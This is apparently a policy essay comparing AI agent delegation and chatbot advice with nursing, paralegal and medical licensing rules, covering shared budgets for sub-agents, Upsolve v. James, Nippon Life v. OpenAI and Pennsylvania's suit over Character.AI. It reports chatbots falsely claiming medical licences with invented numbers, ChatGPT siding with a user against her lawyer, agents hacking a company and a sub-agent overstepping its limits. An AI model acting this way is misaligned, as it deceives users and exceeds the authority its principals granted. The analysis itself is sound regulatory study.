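Narrowing each grant does not always limit the total. Suppose a manager gives an agent $500 to organise a team day. The agent creates three sub-agents to book trains, a room and lunch, and gives each a $500 limit. No sub-agent has a higher limit than its parent, so someone checking each grant separately would find nothing wrong. But together the sub-agents can spend $1,500, or $2,000 if the parent can still spend its $500.

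A limit on the length of the chain does not solve this, because each agent can still create any number of sub-agents. With a *K* of 2, the three sub-agents could each create three more, for a total of twelve agents below the parent with $6,000 between them.

The manager could set the limit in several ways:

| Limit on the three sub-agents | Most they can spend | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| $500 each | $1,500 | Nothing limits the total |
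| $166 each | $498 | Blocks a $220 train booking even if the room cost only $90 |
| $500 shared | $500 | An expensive lunch could leave nothing for the trains |
| $500 shared, and at most $250 each | $500 | Somebody has to choose sensible caps |

The last option is probably best for most purchases, but sub-agents that share a budget can overspend it. Suppose they have spent $200 of a $500 budget, and two of them check the balance at the same moment. Both see $300 left and each spend $250, which brings the total to $700. To prevent this, the payment service has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step before paying anyone. It also has to return the money to the budget if a booking fails.

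The framework's basic check gives a yes or no answer about one agent and one resource, but enforcing a budget requires a running total. A designer could make each permission to pay conditional on approval from the service that keeps the total. Tomašev and colleagues want organisations to verify before deployment that the combined effect of many separate permissions stays within safety limits. Running totals are also needed to limit other things that add up, such as emails to one client or patient records copied out of a database.

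Nurses face a similar problem because their attention is limited. A nurse might safely delegate to any one of three assistants but be unable to supervise all three at once. The guidelines therefore have the nurse consider the available staff and the nurse's own ability to supervise, as well as the task.

### Whether agents should be allowed to pass tasks on

Deployers could copy the nursing rule and ban onward delegation. Such a ban would be easy to enforce. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), for example, each digital credential works for only one named agent, so another agent could not simply borrow it.

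A ban would also keep instructions from getting lost. Suppose the manager tells the agent to book a client's meeting room but not to contact the client before Monday. The agent tells a sub-agent only to "book the client's meeting room", and the sub-agent emails the client on Friday. The sub-agent's permissions do not forbid the email. Tomašev and colleagues describe this danger in long chains, where each agent carries out any request that does not trigger a safety rule, and small misunderstandings spread.

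Supervision also weakens along a chain. A nurse who delegates a task follows up with both the assistant and the patient. In the arrangement that Tomašev and colleagues consider practical for long chains, however, the first agent relies on the second agent's signed report on the third agent's work. The signature proves who wrote the report, but the report is only as reliable as the second agent's checking. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an outside party certify how well the second agent monitors others.

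The strongest argument against a ban is that it can concentrate authority. If Planner could not pass anything on, it would have to read the design document and change the code itself, so an agent with permission to change the code would be reading the hidden instruction. Dividing the work means the agent most exposed to untrusted text can do the least damage.

The nursing ban also depends on having a nurse nearby. An assistant who needs help can find the nurse, who then chooses somebody else. An agent that had to ask a person before every handover might send hundreds of requests a day, too many for anyone to consider properly. It is also hard to decide what counts as passing a task on. An agent that sends a paragraph to a translation model is arguably using a tool, even if that model is larger than the agent.

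Competence is still a concern when a sub-agent is a copy of its parent model, as it often is. The copy shares its parent's weaknesses as well as its abilities, so it may miss its parent's mistakes. It also has only the information about the manager's wishes that its parent passes on.

The analogy with nursing does not fit Planner, the coordinating agent, well. If Planner is like an assistant, it may not delegate. If it is like a nurse, it has to judge which agents are competent and whether the circumstances are right, and nurses may not delegate that judgement to anyone. Copying the nursing rule strictly would therefore rule out coordinating agents.

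Deployers can avoid much of this difficulty by making the main judgements in advance, as a hospital does when it decides which tasks nurses may delegate and to whom. A person would approve a list of sub-agents and the most authority each may receive. The coordinator could then choose among them for each job, but the sub-agents would share one budget and could not delegate further. For work that is easy to check and reverse, this seems better than a flat ban on delegation. For making a bank transfer or deleting a database, the nursing rule is safer, and a person should choose the agent each time.

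The coordinator will sometimes need a sub-agent that is not on the list. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for such cases, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. An agent has no money of its own, so the first option would work only if the company running it agreed to pay. Otherwise the coordinator has to stop and ask, as a nursing assistant does.

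## Supervised paralegals and limited legal licences

A paralegal in a law firm can ask a lawyer for help, just as a nursing assistant can ask a nurse. But Ontario and a few US states also license people to handle some legal matters without a lawyer, so people can do similar work under either delegated or independent authority. Many people now use AI for that work. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that flagged AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people representing themselves.

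### Working under a lawyer's licence

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which most states have adopted in some form. Rule 5.3 covers help from non-lawyers. Partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to set up measures that keep assistants' conduct compatible with lawyers' own duties, such as confidentiality. A lawyer who directly supervises an assistant must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the assistant's conduct is compatible with those duties.

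A lawyer does not break the rule every time a paralegal does something wrong. Lawyers answer for misconduct they ordered or knowingly approved. Managers and supervisors also answer for misconduct if they discover it in time to limit the harm and fail to act. Suppose a paralegal emails a client's medical records to the opposing side. A supervisor who trained the paralegal properly and immediately asks for the records back has probably complied with the rule, but one who notices and keeps quiet has not. The firm may owe the client compensation in both cases.

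Rule 5.3 doesn't list permitted tasks. A lawyer can delegate research, drafting and much else, so whether a paralegal may do a task often depends on whether a lawyer supervises it. The Second Circuit, in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), cites a New York case about a paralegal who used "independent judgment" to help a client fill out a form. Because no lawyer supervised the work, the court in that case held that it was unauthorised practice. A law firm's paralegal could have prepared the same form for a lawyer to check.

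### Practising under a limited licence

A limited licence gives its holder independent authority over a short list of legal matters. The programmes differ greatly in size.

| Programme | Permitted matters | Training | Licence holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario paralegals, since 2007 | Small claims, traffic offences, minor criminal charges, and tribunals such as the one for landlords and tenants | Accredited college course with a work placement, then an exam | More than 10,000 |
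| Washington limited licence legal technicians, created in 2012 | Family law | Degree, legal courses, exams and, at first, 3,000 hours of supervised work | About 40 in practice when the court decided to close the programme |
| Utah licensed paralegal practitioners, since 2019 | Some family matters, evictions and small debt cases | Approved degree, exams and 1,500 hours of experience | A few dozen by 2023 |
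| Arizona legal paraprofessionals, since 2021 | Family law, lower-court civil cases, minor criminal cases and administrative hearings | Approved education or long experience, then exams | A few dozen by 2023 |

Ontario's paralegals can run their own firms and represent clients in Small Claims Court, which has heard claims of up to C$50,000 since October 2025. They must carry liability insurance, and the Law Society of Ontario disciplines them as it does lawyers. In the law society's own five-year review, published in 2012, 74% of clients were satisfied with their paralegal's services and 68% thought they had received good value. Satisfaction is a weak measure of the quality of legal work, since a client may never learn that a better argument was available.

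Washington's technicians could advise clients on divorce and child custody and prepare their documents. They generally charged less per hour than family lawyers. In June 2020 the state's Supreme Court voted to stop admitting new technicians, citing the programme's cost and the small number of people interested. It did not cite harm to clients. Existing technicians kept their licences, and candidates already in training got extra time to qualify.

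The programme was expensive because Washington had to write exams, approve courses and run a disciplinary system for a few dozen people. Few candidates were willing to spend years qualifying to work in a single field of law. One approved AI agent could serve thousands of clients, which would spread these costs more widely. But examiners might have to reassess the agent from scratch whenever the developer replaced the model, whereas Washington examined each technician only once.

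Arizona lets its paraprofessionals speak for clients in court. Utah's original rules didn't allow this, so a client whose case went to a hearing had to hire a lawyer or appear alone. The Utah Supreme Court (2026) has asked a committee how to license more practitioners and help them reach more clients.

### Legal information and legal advice

A leaflet in New York may explain that a collector generally has three years to sue over a credit card debt. But a volunteer who looks at somebody's court papers and says, "You stopped paying five years ago, so tick this box", is practising law, because New York's courts define legal practice to include "the rendering of legal advice and opinions directed to particular clients". *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order* (Judge Kaplan, 2026) cites an earlier decision that allowed a self-help book on estates with sample forms and instructions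 for filling them in.

The line therefore depends mostly on whether the advice is about a particular person's case, not on how hard the question is or whether the answer is right. Giving a neighbour correct advice can be a crime, even though publishing a bad book on the same subject is lawful. Law360's *Non-Atty Advice To Debtors Is Unprotected, 2nd Circ. Told* reports that New York's lawyer conceded in court that a non-lawyer could hand a pamphlet to someone facing legal action, as long as the non-lawyer did not apply legal skill to the facts of that person's case.

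Chatbots blur the distinction between legal information and legal advice. Someone who asks how long a debt collector has to sue gets general information, the kind a leaflet provides. If they then paste in their summons and ask what to do, the chatbot uses the facts of their case to recommend a step. They will probably treat that reply as advice, even though no human wrote it for a particular client.

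Historians disagree with the organised bar about why the restrictions became so broad. Berry and Greenberg (2026) argue in *Brief for Amicus Curiae Cato Institute in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants and Reversal* that lawyers wanted protection from competition. The ABA formed its first committee on unauthorised practice in 1930, and state and local bars then campaigned for statutes. But client protection was also an early concern. Kalish describes an Illinois case from 1841 in which the court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent and explained the law as a protection against "pretenders". That case was about representing somebody in court, while the later campaigns extended to advice and paperwork.

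England and Wales reserve a few legal activities, such as conducting litigation and speaking in court, for authorised people and let anyone give general legal advice. Ontario's controlled acts work similarly in health care. A Utah working group lists this model among its options, according to the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026). Under such a law, an AI agent could tell a tenant that an eviction notice was defective but could not conduct the case. The regulator would not have to decide whether the agent had given information or advice.

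### *Upsolve v. James*

Debt-collection cases make up about a quarter of the lawsuits in New York's state courts. The Second Circuit reports that defendants fail to appear in 70 to 90 percent of them and lose by default, although many don't owe the amount claimed. The state offers defendants a one-page form with a box for each common defence. Some boxes are easy to understand, such as "It is not my debt", but others mention unconscionable contracts or laches, a doctrine about unreasonable delay.

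Upsolve, a nonprofit, wants to train volunteers to help people complete the form for free. One would be John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx whose parishioners often ask him about debt cases. The volunteers would have to stay within a 12-page guide, which Kaplan describes in detail. For each defence, it lists the questions to ask the client and the answers that justify ticking the box. Volunteers could help only people sued in New York's Civil Court who had not yet answered the claim or wanted to amend their answer. Anyone with a default judgment or a child support case would just get a list of legal services. Volunteers would also have to suggest a lawyer to clients who want to countersue the collector.

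All sides agree that the volunteers would be engaging in unauthorised practice under New York law, because they would advise individual clients. The Institute for Justice's *Upsolve v. Letitia James* gives the maximum penalty as four years in jail. The institute represents Upsolve, which argues that the First Amendment protects the advice as speech.

In 2022 a federal judge agreed and temporarily stopped the state from enforcing the law against the programme. He applied strict scrutiny, under which a restriction on speech must be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. The Second Circuit vacated that order in September 2025. It accepted that legal advice is speech, but held that New York's law does not depend on the message, since it applies equally to people who advise creditors and people who advise debtors. The law therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires an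 important government interest and a restriction that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

Kaplan applied the easier test, intermediate scrutiny, and dismissed the case on 6 March 2026. Long extracts from the decision appear in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026). Upsolve said its volunteers would give reliable advice, but Kaplan considered this "beside the point", because the state may make rules for everyone who might advise people being sued. Upsolve could still publish its guide. A lighter training requirement might also protect clients, but under intermediate scrutiny the legislature makes that choice.

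The U.S. Supreme Court declined on 30 March to review the Second Circuit's ruling, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). Upsolve has since appealed against the dismissal, so the case is back at the Second Circuit. Shapiro and Burrus argue in *Amicus Brief* that the state should have to produce evidence that the advice harms people. Wimer (2026), who writes for the Institute for Justice, reports that Upsolve's volunteers gave advice for years while the 2022 order protected them. Such evidence might therefore exist, and a trial could examine what happened to their clients. But Kaplan held that no evidence could show New York's licensing requirements to be unreasonably burdensome.

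Upsolve's supporters also rely on *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The Supreme Court reversed a ruling in Colorado's favour on 31 March 2026 (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Round-Up*, 2026). Berry and Greenberg read the decision as confirming that states cannot weaken speech rights just by licensing an occupation. The decision may help Upsolve less than its supporters hope, because Colorado restricted what licensed counsellors could say to clients, while New York restricts who may give legal advice. For now, New York can still require a licence for individual advice, even when the advice is free and follows an expert-approved script.

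### AI as a lawyer's assistant

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies existing duties, including those in Rule 5.3, to lawyers who use generative AI. Managers need clear policies on using AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and staff follow them and receive training. Lawyers should check how an outside provider of an AI tool protects confidential information, as they would with other outside services. The rules on competence and candour also apply, so a lawyer who files a case citation invented by the software is still responsible for it.

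Lawyers don't have to check all AI output in the same way. In the opinion's example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has read some of the contracts in full and found their summaries accurate, the lawyer need not necessarily read the rest. But a lawyer must not leave tasks that call for professional judgement entirely to AI.

This delegated authority is much like a paralegal's, except that it relies on testing instead of training. As in medical review, checking a sample can miss a rare problem, such as a single lease with a hidden personal guarantee, so the lawyer still has to decide which documents to read in full.

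Opinion 512 is guidance for lawyers, so it gives no protection to somebody who asks a chatbot for help at home.

### DoNotPay and Nippon Life

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of deceptive advertising. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to assess the quality of its legal features. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The final order, issued in early 2025, prohibits it from claiming its service performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence.

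The FTC's case against DoNotPay was about what the company had promised, so the agency did not need to decide whether it had practised law. That made the case easier to bring, but the same approach would do little about a chatbot that gives equally bad advice without advertising itself as a lawyer.

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America is suing OpenAI over advice of that kind, in a case still pending in a federal court in Chicago in October 2026. By the insurer's account, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and wanted to reopen it a year later, but her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented this. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her. ChatGPT said yes, and she dismissed her lawyers. According to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the complaint says she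 then used ChatGPT to prepare 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and started a second lawsuit after losing her motion to reopen the first.

OpenAI replied in May 2026 that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (RTÉ, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a tool that helps people who represent themselves. It also argues that software which predicts text cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract or assist an abuse of the courts. Nippon answers that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and is responsible for its product. Nippon also cites an OpenAI report on AI agents that had hacked another company, in which OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal.

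Kalish thinks a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. The case against OpenAI is harder, partly because Nippon did not use Illinois's 1917 statute against companies that provide legal services. It relied instead on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. A dismissal because of that choice would not settle whether the 1917 statute covers chatbots.

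Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the count of unauthorised practice is misdirected and that the case is about a defective product. On this view, Nippon need only show that ChatGPT foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed a third party. This fits the facts better, because laws on unauthorised practice exist mainly to protect the person who receives the advice, whereas Nippon complains that it had to pay lawyers to answer the filings. The article also regards the ban on legal advice in OpenAI's terms of service as a mere disclaimer, since it does not change what the model can produce.

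### Utah's legal services sandbox

In August 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a legal services sandbox, which lets approved organisations work under waivers of specified rules while the regulator collects data on them. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) explains that Utah waives both the ban on non-lawyers owning law firms and the rules on unauthorised practice. Apart from its separate paraprofessional licence, Arizona changed only its rules on ownership and fee sharing.

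*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) counted 51 authorised organisations and 76,216 services by January 2024. Nine complaints, or one for every 8,468 services, alleged one of the harms that the regulator tracks, such as a wrong legal result or a failure to exercise a right. The regulator also audited three organisations and found no substantial harm.

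These numbers are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how often the advice was wrong. A tenant who misses a good defence because of bad advice may blame the landlord or the judge and never complain. Cornett and colleagues note that nobody systematically collects equivalent data on traditional legal services, so there is no usual complaint rate to compare these numbers with.

The results provide even less evidence about AI working alone. Lawyers or their staff provided about four in five of the services, including those in which software completed forms with a lawyer's involvement. Utah had authorised only one organisation in its "high innovation" category, which is for services provided entirely by technology. That organisation never opened to clients and later withdrew.

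*Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca, 2025) reports that Utah's sandbox shrank from 39 participants in 2022 to 11, while Arizona's programme for non-traditional law firms grew from 19 to 136. Utah's court decided in 2023 to limit the sandbox to services aimed at people who lack legal help.

The Utah working group's draft report of January 2026 concludes that vetting organisations in advance and auditing them afterwards both take too much labour to expand easily. It also advises against relying only on consumer complaints. Utah residents also get advice from general chatbots that are outside the sandbox, and they have no disciplinary body to complain to about it. The group is considering exempting legal technology from enforcement, with mandatory warnings that the service is not a lawyer and may be wrong. The report describes a self-represented litigant in Arizona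 whose AI-generated filing contained more than 1,000 hallucinations, and warnings might not have helped that litigant.

### An agent that helps people answer debt claims

Suppose a nonprofit with no lawyers turns Upsolve's guide into an AI agent, in a state that allows it. The agent asks which court the case is in, goes through the questions for each defence, and fills in the form for the client to sign.

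Rule 5.3 doesn't suit this agent, because no lawyer has accepted the client or will see the advice. The nonprofit could hire a lawyer to approve each form, but with many clients this would take too many hours, as it does for medical AI. A limited licence is a better model because it defines the permitted matters in advance and makes the provider answer directly to the client. The nonprofit would have to hold the authorisation and the insurance, since the agent can't hold either.

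Upsolve's guide already contains most of a workable scope. Software could enforce some of its limits by checking the case number against court records before producing a form. This would be safer than asking clients whether there is a judgment against them, because those who never received the papers may not know. Other limits depend on the conversation. If a client mentions that an abusive partner ran up the debt on her credit card, the agent should refer her to a lawyer even if it can complete the form, since she may need protection as well as a defence.

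The case for access is strongest for people who would otherwise do nothing. Suppose 1,000 people are sued over debts, and 800 of them would default without help. If the agent helps 400 of those 800 to respond, and a tenth of its forms contain a serious mistake, 360 people who would have submitted nothing submit a sound answer. Most of the other 40 are little worse off, because they would have lost by default anyway, though a few might admit to a debt they could have disputed.

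The calculation is different for people who would otherwise have found better help. If another 100 people use the agent instead of going to a legal aid lawyer, ten of them get a seriously flawed answer that the lawyer would probably have avoided. Dela Torre had a lawyer whose advice, on Nippon's account, was correct, and she replaced him with a chatbot. An agent with a limited scope should therefore ask early whether the client already has a lawyer and, if so, refer the client back to that lawyer.

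Lawyers' self-interest explains only part of the support for client protection. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* reports that legal services organisations, consumer law experts and civil rights groups sided with New York, while the NAACP and others backed Upsolve. People facing a lawsuit are easy to mislead, often cannot undo a mistake and may have no remedy. Under Upsolve's user agreement, neither the volunteer nor the programme assumes liability for the outcome, whereas an Ontario paralegal must be insured.

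This narrow agent seems worth allowing for people without a lawyer, provided the nonprofit is insured and has to refer out cases the guide doesn't cover. The argument does not extend to a general chatbot, which will discuss credit card debt, divorce and murder charges. No exam could cover all of that, and a short list of permitted matters would have little effect unless the company also made the model refuse the rest.

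The regulator would also need better evidence than Utah had. Court records could show how many of the agent's clients still lost by default, how many claims the courts dismissed, and how often clients had to correct their answers. Comparing these outcomes with those of similar defendants who used only the paper form would reveal mistakes that the clients never noticed.

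## Who answers when the limits are broken

An Ontario paralegal who mishandles a case may have to answer to the law society, which protects future clients, and the paralegal's insurer may have to compensate the client who was harmed. Health workers who exceed their scope of practice face similar consequences, most of which are based on the assumption that the practitioner is a person.

### A complaint against a nurse

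Suppose a patient at a New York cosmetic clinic asks a registered nurse for fuller lips while the clinic's physician is on holiday. The nurse examines her, chooses a filler and injects it. The filler blocks a small artery and leaves a scar. Nursing includes carrying out regimens that a physician prescribes, but no physician has prescribed anything for this patient, so the nurse is practising medicine. New York's Education Law lists practising a profession "beyond its authorized scope" as professional misconduct.

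The patient complains to the state's Office of Professional Discipline. An investigator collects the clinic's records and interviews the patient and the nurse, and a member of the nursing board advises whether the evidence justifies charges. Many complaints end at this stage because the evidence is weak or the practitioner agrees to a penalty.

This nurse insists that the physician approved the injection by telephone, so the case goes to a hearing. The panel includes members of the nursing board, and the nurse can bring a lawyer and question witnesses. The state only has to show that misconduct is more likely than not. Telephone records show no call, and the panel recommends a penalty. The Board of Regents, which oversees the professions in New York, makes the final decision. It could fine the nurse up to $10,000 on each charge or revoke her licence, but it suspends her for three months and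 puts her on probation for two years.

The state then has 30 days to report the suspension to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of discipline and malpractice payments. The public cannot look up a practitioner there. Hospitals must check it when somebody applies for privileges and every two years afterwards, but they don't have to when they hire a nurse for an ordinary staff job. The report therefore protects patients elsewhere only if the next employer or another state's board checks the data bank.

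### Discipline, prosecution and damages

The suspension does not pay for the patient's treatment. She has to sue for that, and a prosecutor could also bring criminal charges.

| Route | Who brings it | What they must show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board discipline | The state | Misconduct, whether or not it hurt anyone | Anything from a reprimand to loss of the licence |
| Prosecution for unauthorised practice | A prosecutor | Beyond reasonable doubt, that the person did reserved work or claimed to be able to | A fine or prison |
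| Malpractice | The patient | Care below the accepted standard, which caused an injury | Damages |
| Employer's liability | The patient | Negligence by an employee in the course of the job | Damages from the employer |
| Supervisor's liability | The patient or the state | The supervisor's own failure in delegating or overseeing | Damages or discipline |

Unauthorised practice is a felony in New York. A nurse who practises medicine could in principle be charged, though a prosecutor would be more likely to charge someone with no licence. For the malpractice claim, New York treats practising medicine without authority as evidence of negligence unless the defence rebuts it, but the patient still has to prove that the injection caused the scar.

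The clinic would have to pay for the nurse's negligence even if its managers had been careful. This rule gives the patient a defendant with money and gives employers a reason to supervise. It normally applies only when an employee was negligent, but there is disagreement about how strictly courts should enforce that requirement. Law360's *Pa. Justices Urged To Toss $207M UPenn Med Mal Verdict* reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court to overturn a record malpractice verdict because no individual hospital employee was found negligent. The Chamber calls the lower court's approach "team liability". The dispute matters for AI because software cannot be negligent in the way an employee can.

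The physician on holiday would answer for his own mistakes, such as doing nothing when he knew the nurse was treating new patients alone. The state could also discipline him, because New York's rules make it misconduct for a licensee to delegate professional work to someone he has reason to think is unqualified.

### How often boards act

Harris and Byhoff (2017), in *Variations by state in physician disciplinary actions by US medical licensure boards*, used the data bank's records to show that medical boards took an average of 3.75 actions a year for every 1,000 physicians from 2010 to 2014. State rates ranged from 2.13 to 7.93. Physicians' conduct is unlikely to vary almost fourfold between states, so differences between the boards probably explain much of the gap.

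Boards can also be very slow. In 2009, Ornstein, Weber and Moore reported for ProPublica and the *Los Angeles Times* that California's nursing board took an average of three years and five months to investigate and close a complaint. Nurses kept working in the meantime, including some who had made serious errors. The governor replaced most of the board the day after publication, so the figure should be read as an extreme case rather than the usual wait.

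Most medical negligence never leads to a malpractice suit. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) reviewed New York hospital records from 1984. It estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim, and found that most of the claims it traced came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury.

On these figures, a physician's risk of being disciplined in a given year is about one in 270. That may still be enough to make someone careful if they spent a decade training for the only job they know. A company that runs a chatbot has much less reason to worry about such a rare penalty.

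### The chatbot that called itself a psychiatrist

An AI company has no licence for a board to revoke, but the board can ask a court to stop unauthorised practice. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine did this on 1 May 2026, when it sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, a service where users create chatbot characters and talk to those made by others.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired, the chatbot mentioned depression and offered an assessment. He asked whether it could judge if medication would help, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".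 It also claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act prohibits both practising medicine without a licence and claiming to be authorised to practise it. The board does not have to show that anyone was injured, and it asks for an order to stop the conduct, not for damages. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration says the case grew out of a 12-member task force on AI. The state has also opened a hotline and an online form for complaints about bots.

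According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the company argues that its characters are fictional and that notices in the chat tell users to treat everything as fiction and not to rely on characters for professional advice. Cooley doubts that disclaimers will be enough, and warns that a regulator may use them as evidence that a company knew the law. Dechert, another law firm, notes that a user created Emilie, which the company can also raise in its defence. But the company's model generated the replies. If the user's role were a complete defence, nobody would answer for a false licence number that the model made up.

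Character.AI was not unusual in this. White (2026) tested chatbots from five other companies in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, and every chatbot supplied a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. An order against one company would not bind the others, though it would serve as a warning to them.

### California's AB 489

Pennsylvania relied on an old statute, while California decided to make its old statutes apply clearly to software. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) found that the existing rules against posing as a doctor or nurse explicitly covered only individuals and corporations that misrepresented themselves as medical providers. A company whose chatbot posed as a nurse could argue that the company itself had never claimed to be one.

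The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) closes that gap by letting the state enforce its existing bans on misleading professional titles against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the forbidden terms in its advertising or functioning. It also prohibits any wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. So a service that calls its chatbot "your care team's nurse" could break the law even if the chatbot never mentions a licence.

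The relevant licensing board has jurisdiction and can seek an injunction. Each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* gives the starting date as 1 January 2026. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) listed an enforcement code for these cases among the board's tasks.

Delaware has gone further with a 2026 law that, according to Cooley, bars any "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as "registered nurse", holding a health licence or practising medicine. The ban on practising medicine covers what software does rather than what it claims, and is much harder to apply than the ban on titles.

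### States that ban AI therapy

Several states have tried to ban the conduct itself in mental health care. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee arguably doesn't belong on the list, because *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) describes its law as banning AI that is advertised or represents itself as a qualified mental health professional, which is a rule about titles. Rhode Island's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

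Illinois passed its law on AI therapy in August 2025. Lopopolo (2026) explains in *U.S. states are all over the map* that AI there may not hold a therapy conversation with a client, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or read a client's emotions. It may draft a treatment plan only with a licensed professional's approval. Therapists can still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation, compared with $15,000 in Nevada. Maine instead treats unlicensed AI therapy as an unfair trade practice.

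Illinois exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help apps that their makers market only as self-help. The last exemption makes the law depend partly on titles again. If two companies offer the same breathing exercises and the same questions about a user's week, the one that advertises "therapy" is liable, while the one that advertises "self-care" may not be.

Utah lets mental health chatbots operate if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data. A company that files a thorough safety policy with the state gains a defence against the charge of unlicensed practice. This defence gives companies an incentive to write down in advance how their chatbots should behave, which an outright ban does not. The policy helps patients only if someone checks that the chatbot follows it.

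### Why a false title is easier to prove

Pennsylvania's investigator needed a free account, a few questions and the state's own list of licences. He did not have to find an injured patient or hire a psychiatrist to assess the advice, because he could check whether a title appeared in the transcript and whether the licence behind it existed.

A ban on conduct requires someone to decide when talk becomes treatment. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she can't sleep and feels like a failure. Within two minutes, the chatbot could give three kinds of reply. It could say that this sounds exhausting, as a friend might. It could ask how long she has felt this way and whether she has lost her appetite, which a clinician would also ask to assess depression. And it could suggest writing down the thought "I am a failure" with the evidence for and against it, an exercise from cognitive behavioural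 therapy that also appears in many self-help books.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* adds that chatbots lack the usual outward signs of treatment. A human therapist sees people in a clinic by appointment and charges for each visit, while a chatbot is always available, often for a flat monthly price, and people use the same window for homework. A regulator could read the transcripts, but it would need experts to interpret them, and there may be millions.

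The two kinds of ban also face different constitutional risks. A state can punish a false claim to hold a licence without restricting honest advice. A ban on AI therapy restricts conversation, so companies may challenge it under the First Amendment, as Upsolve challenged New York's rules on legal advice. States have some support from the courts. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports a ruling that New Jersey may require out-of-state physicians to obtain its licence before consulting patients there by video, and that this requirement does not trigger strict scrutiny. That case was about human physicians, so it does not settle what a state may do about software.

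The weakness of a title ban is that developers can easily comply by training their models never to claim a licence, and most have reason to do so now that a board has sued. The Petrie-Flom Center therefore expects cases like Emilie to become rare, while chatbots continue to provide something close to care without any title. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit over that kind of conduct. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing the drug that controlled her seizures. Such a schedule could be just as dangerous if the chatbot stated that it was not a doctor.

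A middle course would be to ban a few specific acts that can be proved from a transcript, such as setting a new dose of a prescription drug for a named person, similar to Ontario's controlled acts. The ban would cover the epilepsy case but not the conversation about sleeplessness. Exempting that conversation is probably right for the first two replies and debatable for the third.

### When the practitioner is software

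The fourth premise of the analogy is that someone able to prevent a harm answers for it. The nurse at the cosmetic clinic fits this premise because she held the syringe and could lose her livelihood. An AI agent has no livelihood to lose. A developer can train it to avoid forbidden acts, but that training is closer to a nurse's education than to the threat of suspension. Any threat therefore has to deter the people who build, deploy or supervise the agent.

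Delay also allows more violations by an agent than by a nurse. Suppose each exceeds its scope with one patient in 500. The nurse sees 15 patients a day, 220 days a year, and the agent handles 1,000 a day, every day of the year. While a board spends three years and five months on the first complaint, the nurse exceeds her scope about 23 more times and the agent about 2,500 times.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake in the same circumstances. If a hospital gives ten nurses a badly worded instruction, some of them will probably question it, but ten copies of an agent may all follow it. This repetition does help investigators, who can search the logs for every similar case instead of waiting for each patient to complain.

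Fines charged per violation suit this kind of harm because the total grows with the harm. If every one of Emilie's 45,500 interactions had broken Illinois's law, the maximum fine would have been $455 million. No regulator would prove that many violations or collect that much, but a developer can no longer count on keeping a profitable feature by paying one small fine.

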